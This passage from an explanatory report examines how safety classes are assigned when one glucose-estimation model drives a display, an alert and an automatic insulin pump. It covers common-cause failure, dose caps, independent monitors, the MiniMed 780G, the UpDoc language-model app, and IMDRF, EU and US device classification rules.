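For weapons, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (2018) describe a procedure that makes it easy to see when functions share code, in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*. Analysts grade the consequences of each functional failure, map the safety-significant functions onto the software's architecture, and assign a criticality index to each software function. The glucose model would appear on such a map under the display, which has an index of 4, and under the alert and the pump, which both have an index of 1. Because the model's code appears under all three, it would need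 the work required for index 1.

### The display cannot expose the pump's error

A patient who notices the pump adding insulin might check the phone to see whether the extra insulin is needed. If the model estimates glucose at 170 when it is really 110, the phone also shows 170, and the extra insulin looks right. Later the phone shows glucose exactly on target when it is really 50.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several functions or safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with a simple formula. Suppose the pump and the display used separate estimates, each with a probability p of being dangerously high on a given night. If a share β of those failures affects both estimates together, then:

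Probability that both are wrong = βp + (1 − β)²p²

With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Probability that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 (one shared model) | 1 in 1,000 |

A 10% overlap (β) makes a double failure about 100 times as likely as it would be with full independence. In the actual device, the overlap is 100% for errors in the model, so the display gives no protection against them.

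The display can still expose faults that arise after the model makes its estimate. If the pump's control software keeps delivering insulin while the phone shows 60, an awake patient can see that something is wrong. The makers could therefore count the display as a partial check on the pump's control software, but not on the model.

### What a good advisory record leaves out

If the manufacturer had first sold the device without the pump, most of the model's errors would never have appeared in injury reports. A low number of reports would therefore not show that the model can safely control insulin, though the manufacturer might argue that it does.

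The model produces 288 estimates a day. The pump would act on all of them, while a patient who looks at the phone ten times a day sees about 3%. A false reading on the phone at three in the morning usually harms nobody if it triggers no alert, so there is usually no injury to report.

Patients also correct errors without reporting them. In the invented figures used earlier, 1,000 false readings of 170 led to 4 seizures with the display and would have led to 50 with the pump. The manufacturer knows about the 4 seizures but not the 1,000 errors. To work out the number of errors, it would have to know what share led to a seizure, which depends on how often patients checked.

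| Share of display errors that led to a seizure | Errors behind 4 seizures | Seizures if the pump had acted on them |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 5 |
| 0.4% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.04% | 10,000 | 500 |

A record of 4 seizures is therefore consistent with a pump that would cause 5 seizures if patients didn't catch its errors, or with one that would cause 500. The more careful the patients were, the more errors are missing from the record.

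The pump would also change the data the model receives. When people dose by hand, their glucose patterns reflect a few large injections. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes produces different patterns, and the model may be less accurate on them.

Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* notes that field history and reliability arguments have no effect on a software safety class. Field history can still help the manufacturer find hazards. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 has a procedure for legacy software, meaning software already on the market that lacks enough evidence of compliance with the current standard. The manufacturer assesses reports of incidents and near incidents, how the software fits into the device, and whether its risk controls remain valid. It then compares its existing documents with those the class requires.

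For the glucose model, checking whether the old risk controls remain valid would expose the flaw in the argument, because the main control in the display-only device was the patient, and the pump acts without the patient's involvement. A more useful record would pair the model's estimates with simultaneous blood measurements, including some taken when nobody was looking at the phone.

### One score, several thresholds

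Some models produce a probability, and each function acts when that probability passes a threshold. Suppose the glucose model also predicts the probability that a patient's glucose will exceed 250 mg/dL within an hour. The phone could use this probability to sound an alert, and the pump could use it to add insulin.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let B be the harm that a function prevents when the prediction is right, and H the harm that it causes when the prediction is wrong. If p is the probability of high glucose, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. This gives:

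Threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

A false alert leads to an unnecessary finger-prick test. If that counts as 1 unit of harm and preventing a high counts as 4 units of benefit, the phone should sound the alert when the predicted probability of a high reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. A false prediction is much worse at the pump, because the patient receives insulin they do not need. If that counts as 16 units of harm, the pump should act when the probability reaches 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 80%.

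Suppose the model makes its prediction on 1,000 evenings, and on 100 of them glucose really is about to go high:

| Threshold | Highs predicted, out of 100 | False predictions on the other 900 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 135 |
| 80% | 50 | 9 |

At a 20% threshold, the phone prompts 135 unnecessary finger-prick tests, which a patient might accept in return for warnings of 90 highs. A pump with the same threshold would give 135 unnecessary doses of insulin. At 80%, the pump would give far fewer unnecessary doses, but the phone would miss half the highs. The harm values are invented, and patients would weigh the harms differently, but no single threshold suits both functions.

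It is safer to keep the shared score accurate and put the caution into each function's threshold than to train the model to overstate the risk of high glucose so that alerts are more sensitive. Overstating the risk would be dangerous because the pump uses the same score. A score of 80% might then correspond to a true probability of 50%, and the pump would add insulin too readily even with its own careful threshold.

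### An update for one function changes the others

A similar problem can arise after the device goes on sale. Suppose patients complain about false low-glucose alarms at night, and the makers retrain the model to reduce them. At night, the new version reads 8 mg/dL higher than the old one, so there are fewer alarms and the patients are pleased.

If the model steadily overestimates a patient's glucose, the pump holds it at 110 minus the error. A patient whose old estimates were accurate now spends the night at 102, which does no harm. But the old model read 50 too high for some patients, which left them at 60. The update raises their error to 58, so their glucose settles at 52, below the threshold of 54. Average accuracy across all patients could still improve.

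IEC observed in its original standard that many field incidents relate to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates, and it treats maintenance as no less important than development. The makers of a shared model should test each update as carefully as the class of its most severe function requires, whatever complaint prompted the update. Before releasing the alarm fix, they would need to test what the pump does with the new estimates, especially for patients whose old estimates were already too high.

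### When advice becomes automatic

A model's class can also become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose a hospital buys a version of the glucose device that suggests insulin doses to nurses. Its IT department later connects the device to the ordering system, so that each suggestion becomes an order and a pump delivers the dose. The model suggests the same doses as before, but nurses can no longer reject them before delivery. The function and the model behind it both need a new classification.

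Under MIL-STD-882E, the dose suggestion could have qualified for control category 3 if a nurse had a separate blood-glucose meter and there were other independent safeguards. For a potentially fatal overdose, category 3 gives a software criticality index of 2. If the software orders doses automatically and nobody can intervene, it moves to category 1 and the index becomes 1, which also requires analysis of the code. The severity is catastrophic in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at severity would see no change.

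In section 4.4.1 of the standard, the Department of Defense recommends re-evaluating all control categories when existing software functions join a system of systems, meaning separate systems that work together. Analysts should examine the functional and physical interfaces for ways the existing functions could contribute to accidents in the larger system. This recommendation fits the hospital, which has connected a dose calculator, an ordering system and a pump, though it does not cover every reuse of software.

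A broader part of the standard requires the program office to consider changes to a system's interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions after it enters service. The responsible authority must formally accept any new or increased risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also tell analysts to look for new hazards whenever the system or its operational use changes.

A higher class can also create work for suppliers. NASA requires project managers to update their plans and begin changing supplier contracts when a system moves to a higher or lower software class. The hospital might have to ask the model's supplier for design records and test results that an advisory product never needed. If the supplier cannot produce them, the hospital may have to keep the nurse's approval step.

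A small change to a screen can make a function more automatic, just as new wiring can. If each suggested dose goes ahead unless a nurse declines it within ten minutes, the function has moved from advice to supervised action. If the nurse is usually with another patient during those ten minutes, it is close to direct action. The people who maintain the risk file may never hear of such a change, because the IT department sees it as only a setting. The Department of Defense therefore requires procedures that keep risk staff informed, for example by including them in approving changes.

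### One model, separate models or a safeguard

The makers of the glucose device have three main options. They can assure the shared model to the highest class, train separate models for advice and action, or keep the shared model and put an independent safeguard between it and the patient.

| Option | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model, assured to the highest class | Every change needs testing for the pump | One error still affects every function |
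| Separate models | Two models to develop, test and monitor | Both models may make the same error |
| One model with an independent safeguard | A second system to build, and unnecessary interventions | The display and alert still use the wrong estimate |

#### Assuring one model to the highest class

ZVEI describes a similar choice for cars. In a "maximum ASIL design", developers build all the software in a control unit to the highest level that any of its functions needs. This avoids the complexity and slower performance that barriers between components can cause, and it improves the quality of the less critical parts. But it takes more work, and developers have difficulty including third-party software whose development they cannot inspect. A manufacturer that buys a trained model from another company may have the same difficulty.

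For the glucose device, this option also slows improvements to the alerts, because each improvement has to pass the pump's tests. The highest class does not guarantee a correct estimate. ZVEI cautions that software developed to a high level is not free of errors, and that this design does nothing to stop errors from spreading.

#### Training separate models

With separate models, the makers could tune the phone's model for sensitive alerts and update it without changing the pump. But they would have to train, test and monitor two models, and explain to patients why the phone shows 118 while the pump acts on 110. They might also save less than they expect, because a patient can die if an alert fails to sound, so the phone's model would still be in class C unless the alert used the pump's model.

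Two models can also fail together, particularly if the makers train them on the same data. If the data contain few readings taken after hard exercise, both models may be inaccurate then. If the blood measurements used as the correct answers were consistently too high, both models learn to read too high. This can happen even if different teams write the code and choose different kinds of model. The two models also share a live input, so a faulty sensor can cause errors in both.

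Agreement between the models is weak evidence that either is right, because a reading of 170 from one and 168 from the other could both be wrong because of the same gap in the training data. Under the formula for common-cause failures, if each model makes a dangerous error on 1 night in 1,000 and half of those errors are shared, both fail on about 1 night in 2,000, compared with 1 in a million if their errors were fully independent.

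The makers can estimate the overlap by counting how often both models are wrong on the same reading. They should use patients and sensors that differ from those in the training data, because a test set from the same source may have the same gaps and faulty measurements. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) requires engineers to analyse dependent failures rather than assume that two elements fail independently.

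#### Adding an independent safeguard

*How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes work by Braband and Schäbe in which a conventional "guardian" program limits the risk from a machine-learning component's output. The makers can develop the guardian with established safety methods even if they cannot fully explain the model. For the glucose device, the guardian could limit how much insulin the pump delivers in an hour.

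The limit works only if it does not depend on the model. A cap on delivered insulin needs no glucose estimate, but a rule that stops the pump when the estimate falls below 70 fails along with the model. ZVEI suggests plausibility checks, such as comparing a reading with earlier ones, for catching single, sporadic faults. That comparison might catch a sudden jump from 110 to 170, but it would miss the error if the model had read 60 too high since the patient put on the sensor.

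The safeguard costs money to develop. In its guidance on the 2006 edition, Team-NB holds that software which protects against a class C hazard must also be in class C, even if it could never injure anyone on its own. But a simple limit on insulin is much easier to analyse than a trained model. The makers also have to accept that the limit will sometimes withhold insulin from a patient who needs it.

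Team-NB allowed only hardware safeguards to lower the class of the software they protect against, which ruled out user training and review by a doctor. The 2015 amendment also accepts independent software systems and health care procedures. According to the Johner Institute, independent software must run on its own hardware to lower the class. A monitor inside the same software system can reduce the risk but can't lower the class.

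For the glucose device, one model with an independent insulin limit looks like the best value. The limit reduces the most dangerous effect of a high estimate without the expense of a second model, whose errors might overlap with the first's. The model would still be in class C, because the limit would not protect a patient who sleeps through a severe low if the alert fails to sound. Adding the limit fits the Johner Institute's advice to separate software to reduce risk rather than paperwork.

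## Design measures that limit harm from automatic action

Nobody checks the pump's doses while the patient sleeps, so safety has to come from the pump's design. Engineers can cap the dose, account for insulin already given, compare the glucose estimate with a second sensor, or add a monitor that can stop delivery. When something is wrong, the pump can fall back to a safe rate or hand control to a person.

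A cap can lower the severity class by making the worst credible harm milder, while a check that catches most errors only makes that harm rarer.

### Caps on dose and rate of change

When the true glucose is 110 and the model reads 170, a pump without a cap adds 1.5 units and takes the patient to 50. Suppose the makers cap extra insulin, meaning anything above the usual background flow, at 0.75 units in any four hours, roughly the time a dose takes to have its full effect. One unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so after four hours:

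Lowest glucose = 110 − (0.75 × 40) = 80 mg/dL

That is a safe level, but the cap has only delayed the harm. The model now reads 140, so the pump adds another 0.75 units, and by morning the patient is at 50 anyway. A cap on each dose helps even less. If the pump can add at most 0.1 units every five minutes, it still delivers the full 1.5 units in 15 doses over 75 minutes.

| Cap on extra insulin | Extra insulin in eight hours | Lowest glucose |
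|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 units | 50 |
| 0.1 units per five-minute dose | 1.5 units | 50 |
| 0.75 units in any four hours | 1.5 units | 80 after four hours, 50 by morning |
| 0.75 units in a night | 0.75 units | 80 |

The nightly cap gives the most protection, but it also limits necessary treatment. A patient whose glucose really is 230 needs 3 units of insulin but would get only 0.75 and end the night at 200.

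A cap limits how far the pump can lower glucose, so the patient's final glucose also depends on the starting level. If the true glucose is 80 and the model reads 140, the pump adds 0.75 units, which every cap in the table allows over a night, and the patient falls to 50. Caps are most useful against large errors. If the model read 410 instead of 110, an uncapped pump would add 7.5 units, enough to kill the patient. With the nightly cap, the patient would fall only to 80.

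Designers can also limit how quickly the flow rises from one reading to the next. If a single reading jumps to 300 and the next is normal, the pump will have raised the flow only slightly. This limit does not protect against an estimate that drifts upward over several hours.

Caps on real devices can be loose. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, an automated insulin system, can automatically give up to 12 correction doses an hour, with a limit of 8% of the patient's daily insulin in 45 minutes, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. For someone who uses 45 units a day, that limit is 3.6 units, so the cap would not stop the 1.5-unit error. A cap may also cover only one way of delivering insulin. The MiniMed technical guide lists a maximum background rate, 2 units an hour by default, that applies only when the pump is in manual mode.

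### Counting the insulin already given

The pump's software can subtract active insulin, meaning insulin still at work in the body, from each new dose:

Dose = (reading − target) ÷ 40 − active insulin

Five minutes after the first 1.5 units, the reading is still 170, but the new dose is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 units. The count keeps doses from accumulating but doesn't prevent the first one, which was based on a wrong reading.

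The pump's count also leaves out insulin injected by syringe or pen, so FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for the 780G includes a boxed warning that patients should not use automatic delivery for a time after such an injection. If the tube under the skin leaks, the pump instead counts insulin that never reached the body and gives too little.

*The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes associations, explains that the 780G's displayed "active insulin" includes meal and correction doses but leaves out background insulin, even when the system has raised it automatically. A patient may therefore not see all the insulin the pump has delivered. The statement also describes how corrections can build up around exercise. When a patient eats carbohydrate before a run, the pump responds to the rising glucose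 with insulin, and the run then lowers glucose further, which can start a cycle of repeated lows. An exercise setting on the 780G prevents these automatic corrections.

### A second sensor and a monitor that can stop delivery

A second sensor can expose an error in the first. FDA's summary for the 780G reports 9,723 paired readings from children and teenagers who wore two sensors of the same type at once. The paired readings differed by 8.2% on average. At a glucose level of 110 mg/dL, that is about 9 mg/dL, so a gap of 60 mg/dL would stand out.

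Two sensors can also be wrong in the same way. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for SmartAdjust, the dosing software in the Omnipod 5 pump system, warns that the drug hydroxyurea can falsely raise sensor readings and lead to an overdose of insulin. A second sensor of the same type would probably read high too. The comparison also fails if the same model converts both signals to glucose values and adds the same error to each.

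Suppose the invented device also has a second sensor with its own software, and a separate monitor that blocks extra insulin whenever that sensor reads below 100. By itself, the monitor acts too late. The pump can deliver all 1.5 units while the true glucose is still 110. By the time the second sensor reads below 100, the insulin is in the body and the patient's glucose is falling toward 50.

With the four-hour cap added, the pump gives only 0.75 units at first. The patient's glucose falls to 80 mg/dL, and the monitor blocks the next dose. In the worst case, glucose starts at 100, where the monitor still allows extra insulin, and falls to 70. If the second sensor reads 9 mg/dL too high, the lowest value is about 61, still above the threshold of 54. The cap limits the insulin already in the body when the monitor acts, and the monitor stops the repeated doses that the cap would allow.

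The monitor also needs a limit on how long it can stop insulin, because stopping all insulin for too long can cause ketoacidosis. One of Medtronic's low-glucose features stops insulin for 30 minutes to two hours and then resumes delivery automatically, according to an FDA record reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. In its summary for the 780G, FDA considers a two-hour stop unlikely to cause clinically significant ketoacidosis, even if the patient's glucose was normal or high. But a glucose reading stuck at 50 could trigger repeated stops, so the design should also require some insulin delivery between them.

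### Safe fallback and handover

When data are missing, the pump can return to a preset background rate instead of stopping or acting on the last reading. For example, after 20 minutes without sensor data, SmartAdjust gives no more than the programmed background insulin until a valid reading arrives.

The preset rate can be wrong for a particular night. Suppose the patient exercised in the evening and needs 0.3 units an hour less than usual. Over ninety minutes, the preset rate delivers 0.45 units too much, which lowers glucose by 18 mg/dL. That is usually tolerable, but the surplus grows if the fallback continues until morning. The fallback also does not protect against incorrect data that arrive on time.

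Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that FDA had assessed the controller's fail-safe modes but still warned that lost communication or a cyberattack could cause incorrect insulin delivery.

Handing control to a person works only if the person has time to respond. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, an alarm at 64 mg/dL leaves 10 minutes before glucose reaches 54, and an alarm at 100 leaves 46 minutes. A handover also needs a fallback for a patient who does not wake up. FDA's *MiniMed 630G System with SmartGuard* describes an older pump that suspends insulin for cases when the user cannot respond to the low-glucose alarm.

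### How the MiniMed 780G arranges the layers

FDA approved an updated 780G on April 18, 2025, for people with type 1 diabetes aged 7 and over. The pump receives a sensor reading every five minutes. In automatic mode it raises, lowers or stops the background flow and gives correction doses without asking the patient. Its main layers are:

| Layer | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
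| Dose limits | Cap the automatic flow and the correction doses | A moderate overdose |
| Forecast | Estimates whether a correction would take glucose below 79 within two hours | A falsely high reading, which can raise the forecast too |
| Insulin count | Takes account of recent meal and correction doses | Injections by syringe or pen |
| Mandatory alarms | Sound at 64 mg/dL, and after three hours at 250 or above | A low that the sensor reads as normal |
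| Safe background rate | Replaces automatic adjustment for up to 90 minutes when sensor data are inadequate | Wrong data that look adequate |
| Manual mode | Returns control to the patient if the fault lasts longer | A patient who sleeps through the change |

The safe background rate also starts when the pump has delivered at its maximum or minimum limit for too long. This check can reveal a problem without a second glucose reading. It would catch an estimate that keeps the pump running at full rate all night, but an error of 60 mg/dL might never push the pump to its limit.

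Most of the other layers depend on the same sensor. FDA states that a falsely high reading could cause the pump to deliver too much insulin and also to miss low-glucose suspensions and alarms. This marketed product therefore has the same common-cause failure as the invented device. The pump's separate features for suspending insulin at low glucose are available only in manual mode, and in automatic mode the same function adds insulin and turns it off.

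Under the approved labelling, patients in manual mode must base treatment decisions on a blood-glucose meter, not on the sensor. This last layer of protection therefore depends on the patient as well as the equipment, and FDA lists pump therapy as unsuitable for people who are unwilling or unable to use a meter.

The alarms miss some lows even when the sensor works normally. In a study of the sensor in 7- to 17-year-olds, an alert set at 65 mg/dL missed 25 of 89 lows (28%), counting any alert within 30 minutes as a success. Adding predictive alerts reduced the misses to 8 of 89 (9%), but 43% of all alerts were then false.

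#### Severe lows in the trials

In the main trial of the updated 780G, 222 people used the automatic mode for about three months. The FDA lists no cases of severe low glucose among the 112 participants aged 7 to 17 and two reports of low glucose among the 110 adults. It concludes that there were no reports of severe low glucose related to the system.

Omnipod 5 had similar results in a 13-week trial with 240 people. Three had severe low blood sugar, meaning they needed another person's help, and FDA attributes none of the three cases to automatic delivery or a malfunction. One person developed ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body, which a glucose cap or an insulin count would not prevent.

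The results are good, but the trials were too small to rule out rare failures. With no system-related severe lows among 222 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4% in three months (3 ÷ 222). Neither trial had a control group, and the 780G trial excluded people who had recently had two or more severe lows leading to medical help, a coma or seizures.

The trial also measured low glucose with the device's own sensor. Adults spent 0.2% of their time below 54 mg/dL, or about three minutes a day, and younger participants spent 0.4%. If a sensor had read 110 mg/dL when the true glucose was 50, the trial would have counted that time as normal.

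### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed protocol

Designers can also restrict what a model is allowed to do. UpDoc is a prescription app that adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, who can talk to it by voice or text. FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). In June 2026 the company announced clearance of what it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", in a press release that its investor Cathay Innovation published as *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform* (2026).

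The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, reports that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. FDA's documents never mention a language model, so the limits on the model have to be worked out from the limits on the product. In its clearance summary, FDA (2025) divides the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
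|---|---|
| Insulin type, starting and maximum dose, adjustment rule and glucose target | The healthcare provider |
| Next dose | A calculation based solely on the provider's protocol |
| Response to a symptom listed in the protocol | The protocol, which may change the dose or lock the system |
| Response to any other symptom | The system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |
| Whether to inject | The patient |

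The conversational agent may collect glucose values, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and pass on the resulting instructions. It may not choose a dose or rewrite the protocol, and the product as a whole does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc extends this restriction to pre-approved future changes, which must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

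UpDoc is an advisory function, because the patient decides whether to inject. But no clinician has to approve each new dose, so the protocol limits how the dose can change. By default, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time, though the provider can set a different limit. The dose can increase only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the provider.

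Like a cap on each pump dose, the 20% limit doesn't stop repeated increases from adding up. A patient who starts at 20 units and has four 20% increases ends up at 41 units (20 × 1.2⁴), possibly within 12 days. The provider's maximum dose limits the total.

A fixed protocol can also give the wrong dose if the agent records the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says "one seventeen" and the agent records 170. If the target range is 80 to 130, the dose should stay the same, but the protocol increases the insulin. Averaging helps only partly, since two readings of 117 and one misheard 170 average 135, which is still above the range. If the agent fails to record a symptom, the system does not lock. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies the main risk from the language model as failing to extract the right facts and send them to the right place.

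FDA's public documents give no error rate for that step. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests for the clearance, but no clinical testing. FDA judged that users could operate the product safely. A test of the agent would need to include accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves, and measure how often the recorded facts differ from what the patient meant.

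The division of authority may not last. In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. If a later product lets the model choose treatments, its safety case can no longer rest on the fixed protocol.

### When a safeguard earns credit

A safeguard can justify a lower class only if it still works when the model is wrong. It must therefore be independent of the model, tested with realistic faults, and developed to the class of the hazard it protects against.

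It can be hard to spot when a safety limit depends on the model. The 780G calculates a patient's daily insulin from the amount it has delivered, and limits correction doses to a percentage of that figure. If a sensor read high for weeks, the pump could deliver more insulin and so raise the limit that is supposed to contain the error. For the invented device, a clinician should set the limit, and a separate chip could enforce it by counting the turns of the pump's motor and cutting the power once the limit is reached.

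Makers should test the safeguards by feeding false sensor signals into the complete pump and measuring the insulin that comes out. The tests should include large errors, slow drift, frozen readings and low starting glucose, because each can defeat a different safeguard. Every combination of parts also needs evidence. FDA approved the updated 780G with two types of sensor, but only one was in the trial. For the other, Medtronic relied on simulations and data from patients outside the United States.

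A safeguard that rarely acts can also break without anyone noticing. If a monitor's hardware fails at a rate of λ per year and the device tests it every T years, then on average:

Share of time without protection ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If the monitor fails once in 50 years and is tested yearly, the patient is unprotected 1% of the time. A daily self-test reduces this to less than 0.003%. This calculation covers random hardware faults, but a mistake in the monitor's design could pass every self-test.

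The last condition is about development work. For a monitor that protects against a fatal overdose, it means class C under IEC 62304.

If the invented pump's safeguards meet all three conditions, its failures might look like this:

| Pump failure | Safeguards that still work | Worst credible result | Severity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 60 too high all night | Four-hour cap, and monitor with its own sensor | Glucose of about 60 | Minor |
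| Reading frozen at 50 | Two-hour limit on stops, with background insulin in between | High glucose that may need treatment | Serious |
| Both sensors too high for the same reason | Four-hour cap only | Glucose of 50 or lower by morning | Catastrophic |

The pump can move from "catastrophic" to "serious" only if the makers show that the last failure is not credible. A warning against using the pump with hydroxyurea would not be enough, because a patient might miss it. A second sensor that measures glucose in a different way would be stronger evidence, provided that tests show the drug does not affect both sensors. The cap and monitor make the pump safer, but it should stay in the "catastrophic" class until the makers have that evidence.

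## How regulators grade advice and automatic action

Makers assign severity classes themselves, but a regulator's device class determines how much outside scrutiny a product gets before it goes on sale. The pump in the hypothetical glucose device would get close scrutiny almost anywhere. Regulators differ more over the display and the suggested dose, which use the same estimate but leave the decision to the patient.

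### The international grid of 2014

In 2014, IMDRF proposed a grid for classifying medical software in its document N12. The rows describe the patient's condition, and the columns describe how much the software's information matters to the care decision. Each cell assigns a category from I (least impact on patients) to IV (greatest impact).

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
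|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next step in care, for example by helping someone use a medicine safely. It "informs" management if it offers options or background that nobody needs to act on soon. A condition is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability.

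Advisory software can be in a higher category on this grid than software that treats patients directly. Software that guides the treatment of a critical condition is in category III, while software that itself treats a non-serious condition is in category II.

Severe low glucose can kill, so the glucose device belongs in the critical row. The suggested dose guides treatment, so it falls in category III. The display is also in category III if patients dose from the reading, but a screen showing only last month's average would probably be in category II.

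The grid does not cover the pump, because N12 applies only to software that performs its function without being part of a hardware medical device. If the grid covered the pump, pump software that treats a critical condition would be in category IV.

The columns don't measure autonomy, however. One of N12's category IV examples is software that analyses brain images so that doctors can choose a treatment for acute stroke. The doctors still decide, but the software is in the same category as an unattended insulin pump would be.

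### What IMDRF added in 2025

IMDRF's January 2025 document, N81, supplements the grid and also covers software inside hardware, so it applies to the pump. It lists four degrees of autonomy: non-autonomous, supervised, conditionally autonomous and fully autonomous. IMDRF treats autonomy as one of many features, along with the user, the setting and the timing of the output.

IMDRF gives the same "late" timing to its glucose monitor that drives a basal insulin pump and to software that only suggests a dose for a person to consider, but the two differ in autonomy.

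IMDRF also suggests questions for risk analysis, including whether the output is the only information needed to drive the next action and whether the software creates a single point of failure. For the pump at night, the answer to both is yes. The low-glucose alert only gives advice, but it is also a single point of failure if the patient is asleep.

#### The same software in different uses

IMDRF considers two otherwise identical products to be different devices if their contexts of use differ. One of the three pairs it uses to compare risks is a pain-relief example in which one group of patients has no other treatment.

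Another pair of examples concerns software that shows trends from a wearable monitor for people with heart failure. Only patients see the trends in the first version, while in the second their healthcare providers also see them and may use them in treatment decisions. Some hazards may be less likely in the second version because a provider can interpret the data better and the patient no longer has to work out when to contact a doctor. But the software must present its information properly to both kinds of user. IMDRF cautions that a trained user does not by itself mean more or fewer hazards.

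The glucose device could share its readings with a clinic in the same way. A nurse might notice a strange pattern during office hours, but nobody at the clinic would catch a false reading overnight. The makers would also have to reassess the display's risk if the clinic began to change prescriptions based on those readings.

In IMDRF's remaining pair, software grades the symptoms of Parkinson's disease using measurements from either a regulated medical device or a consumer wearable. The wearable may pose more hazards because the software's developer does not control its performance. If the glucose model started using data from a fitness watch to anticipate exercise, the watch's errors could affect the display, the suggested dose and the pump, even though none of them would have become more autonomous.

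In N81, IMDRF also counts reduced effectiveness as harm, such as when wrong or missing data make a decision worse, whether or not a patient is hurt. A false reading of 170 would count even if the patient ignored it.

IMDRF doesn't turn any of this into new categories. It doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful, and it leaves device classes to each jurisdiction. N81 is therefore more useful for explaining why two functions differ than for deciding the class of either.

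### Rules 11 and 22 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves, but for the higher classes they need a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body. Rule 11 covers software:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs diagnostic or treatment decisions that may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
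| Informs such decisions that may cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Informs other diagnostic or treatment decisions | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other processes in the body | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

Under the wording of Rule 11, the class depends on what the decision could lead to, and it is no lower when a person makes that decision carefully. This is close to grading severity as if nobody will catch the error.

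Many makers also consult MDCG 2019-11, a guidance document from a group of EU national authorities, who revised it in June 2025. The guidance relates Rule 11 to the 2014 IMDRF grid, matching category IV software to EU class III, category III to class IIb, and categories II and I to class IIa. The display and the suggested dose are both in category III, so they would be in class IIb.

The wording of the rule can support a higher class than the guidance does. A wrong suggested dose can be fatal, so a notified body could argue for class III. The guidance assigns a lower class because the software only drives treatment, a distinction that does not appear in the rule. Makers who plan on class IIb would be wise to settle the class with their notified body early.

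#### Closed loops and defibrillators

Rule 22 puts powered treatment devices in class III, whatever the severity of a particular failure, if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". Its examples are closed-loop systems, which measure the body and adjust treatment automatically, and automated external defibrillators. The glucose device's pump is a closed-loop system.

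Many defibrillators analyse the heart rhythm and determine whether a shock is appropriate, but a bystander must press the button to deliver it. The bystander usually cannot judge the rhythm, so pressing the button adds little to the machine's assessment. A patient who taps to accept a suggested dose may be in a similar position if they have no separate meter, although Rule 22 does not apply to every device with a confirmation button.

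The dose function could also end up in class III by another route, because under the regulation, software that drives a device takes that device's class. When the patient taps to confirm, the phone signals the pump to deliver insulin. An ordinary insulin pump is usually in class IIb, so the phone's dosing software would be too. If the same phone drives a closed-loop pump, its dosing software moves up to class III, even if the doses stay the same.

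If several rules apply to one device, the strictest one determines its class. If the makers sell the sensor, phone software and pump as a single device, Rule 22 puts the whole product in class III. They could instead sell the display as a separate product and argue that it belongs in class IIb. The model inside the pump would still need to meet the class III requirements.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would relax Rule 11 and move some software into lower classes. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes become law. A change to Rule 11 alone would not affect the pump, which Rule 22 covers.

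### When US device law does not apply to advice

In the United States, some advisory software is not a medical device at all. Congress excluded certain decision-support functions in 2016. A function has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
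3. It supports a healthcare professional or gives them recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes two of the agency's considerations. The software should support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, and the professional should be able to review the reasons for its advice.

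None of the glucose functions qualifies, because the model analyses a sensor signal and its user is a patient. A hospital version that advised nurses would meet the third condition but still fail the first.

The four conditions don't include severity. Suppose a program reads a patient's coded records and advises a doctor to stop verapamil, as the language model in the British medication study did. If the doctor could properly review the reasons, the program might fall outside device law, even though following bad advice could cause severe harm. FDA can still regulate such software, but only after formally finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

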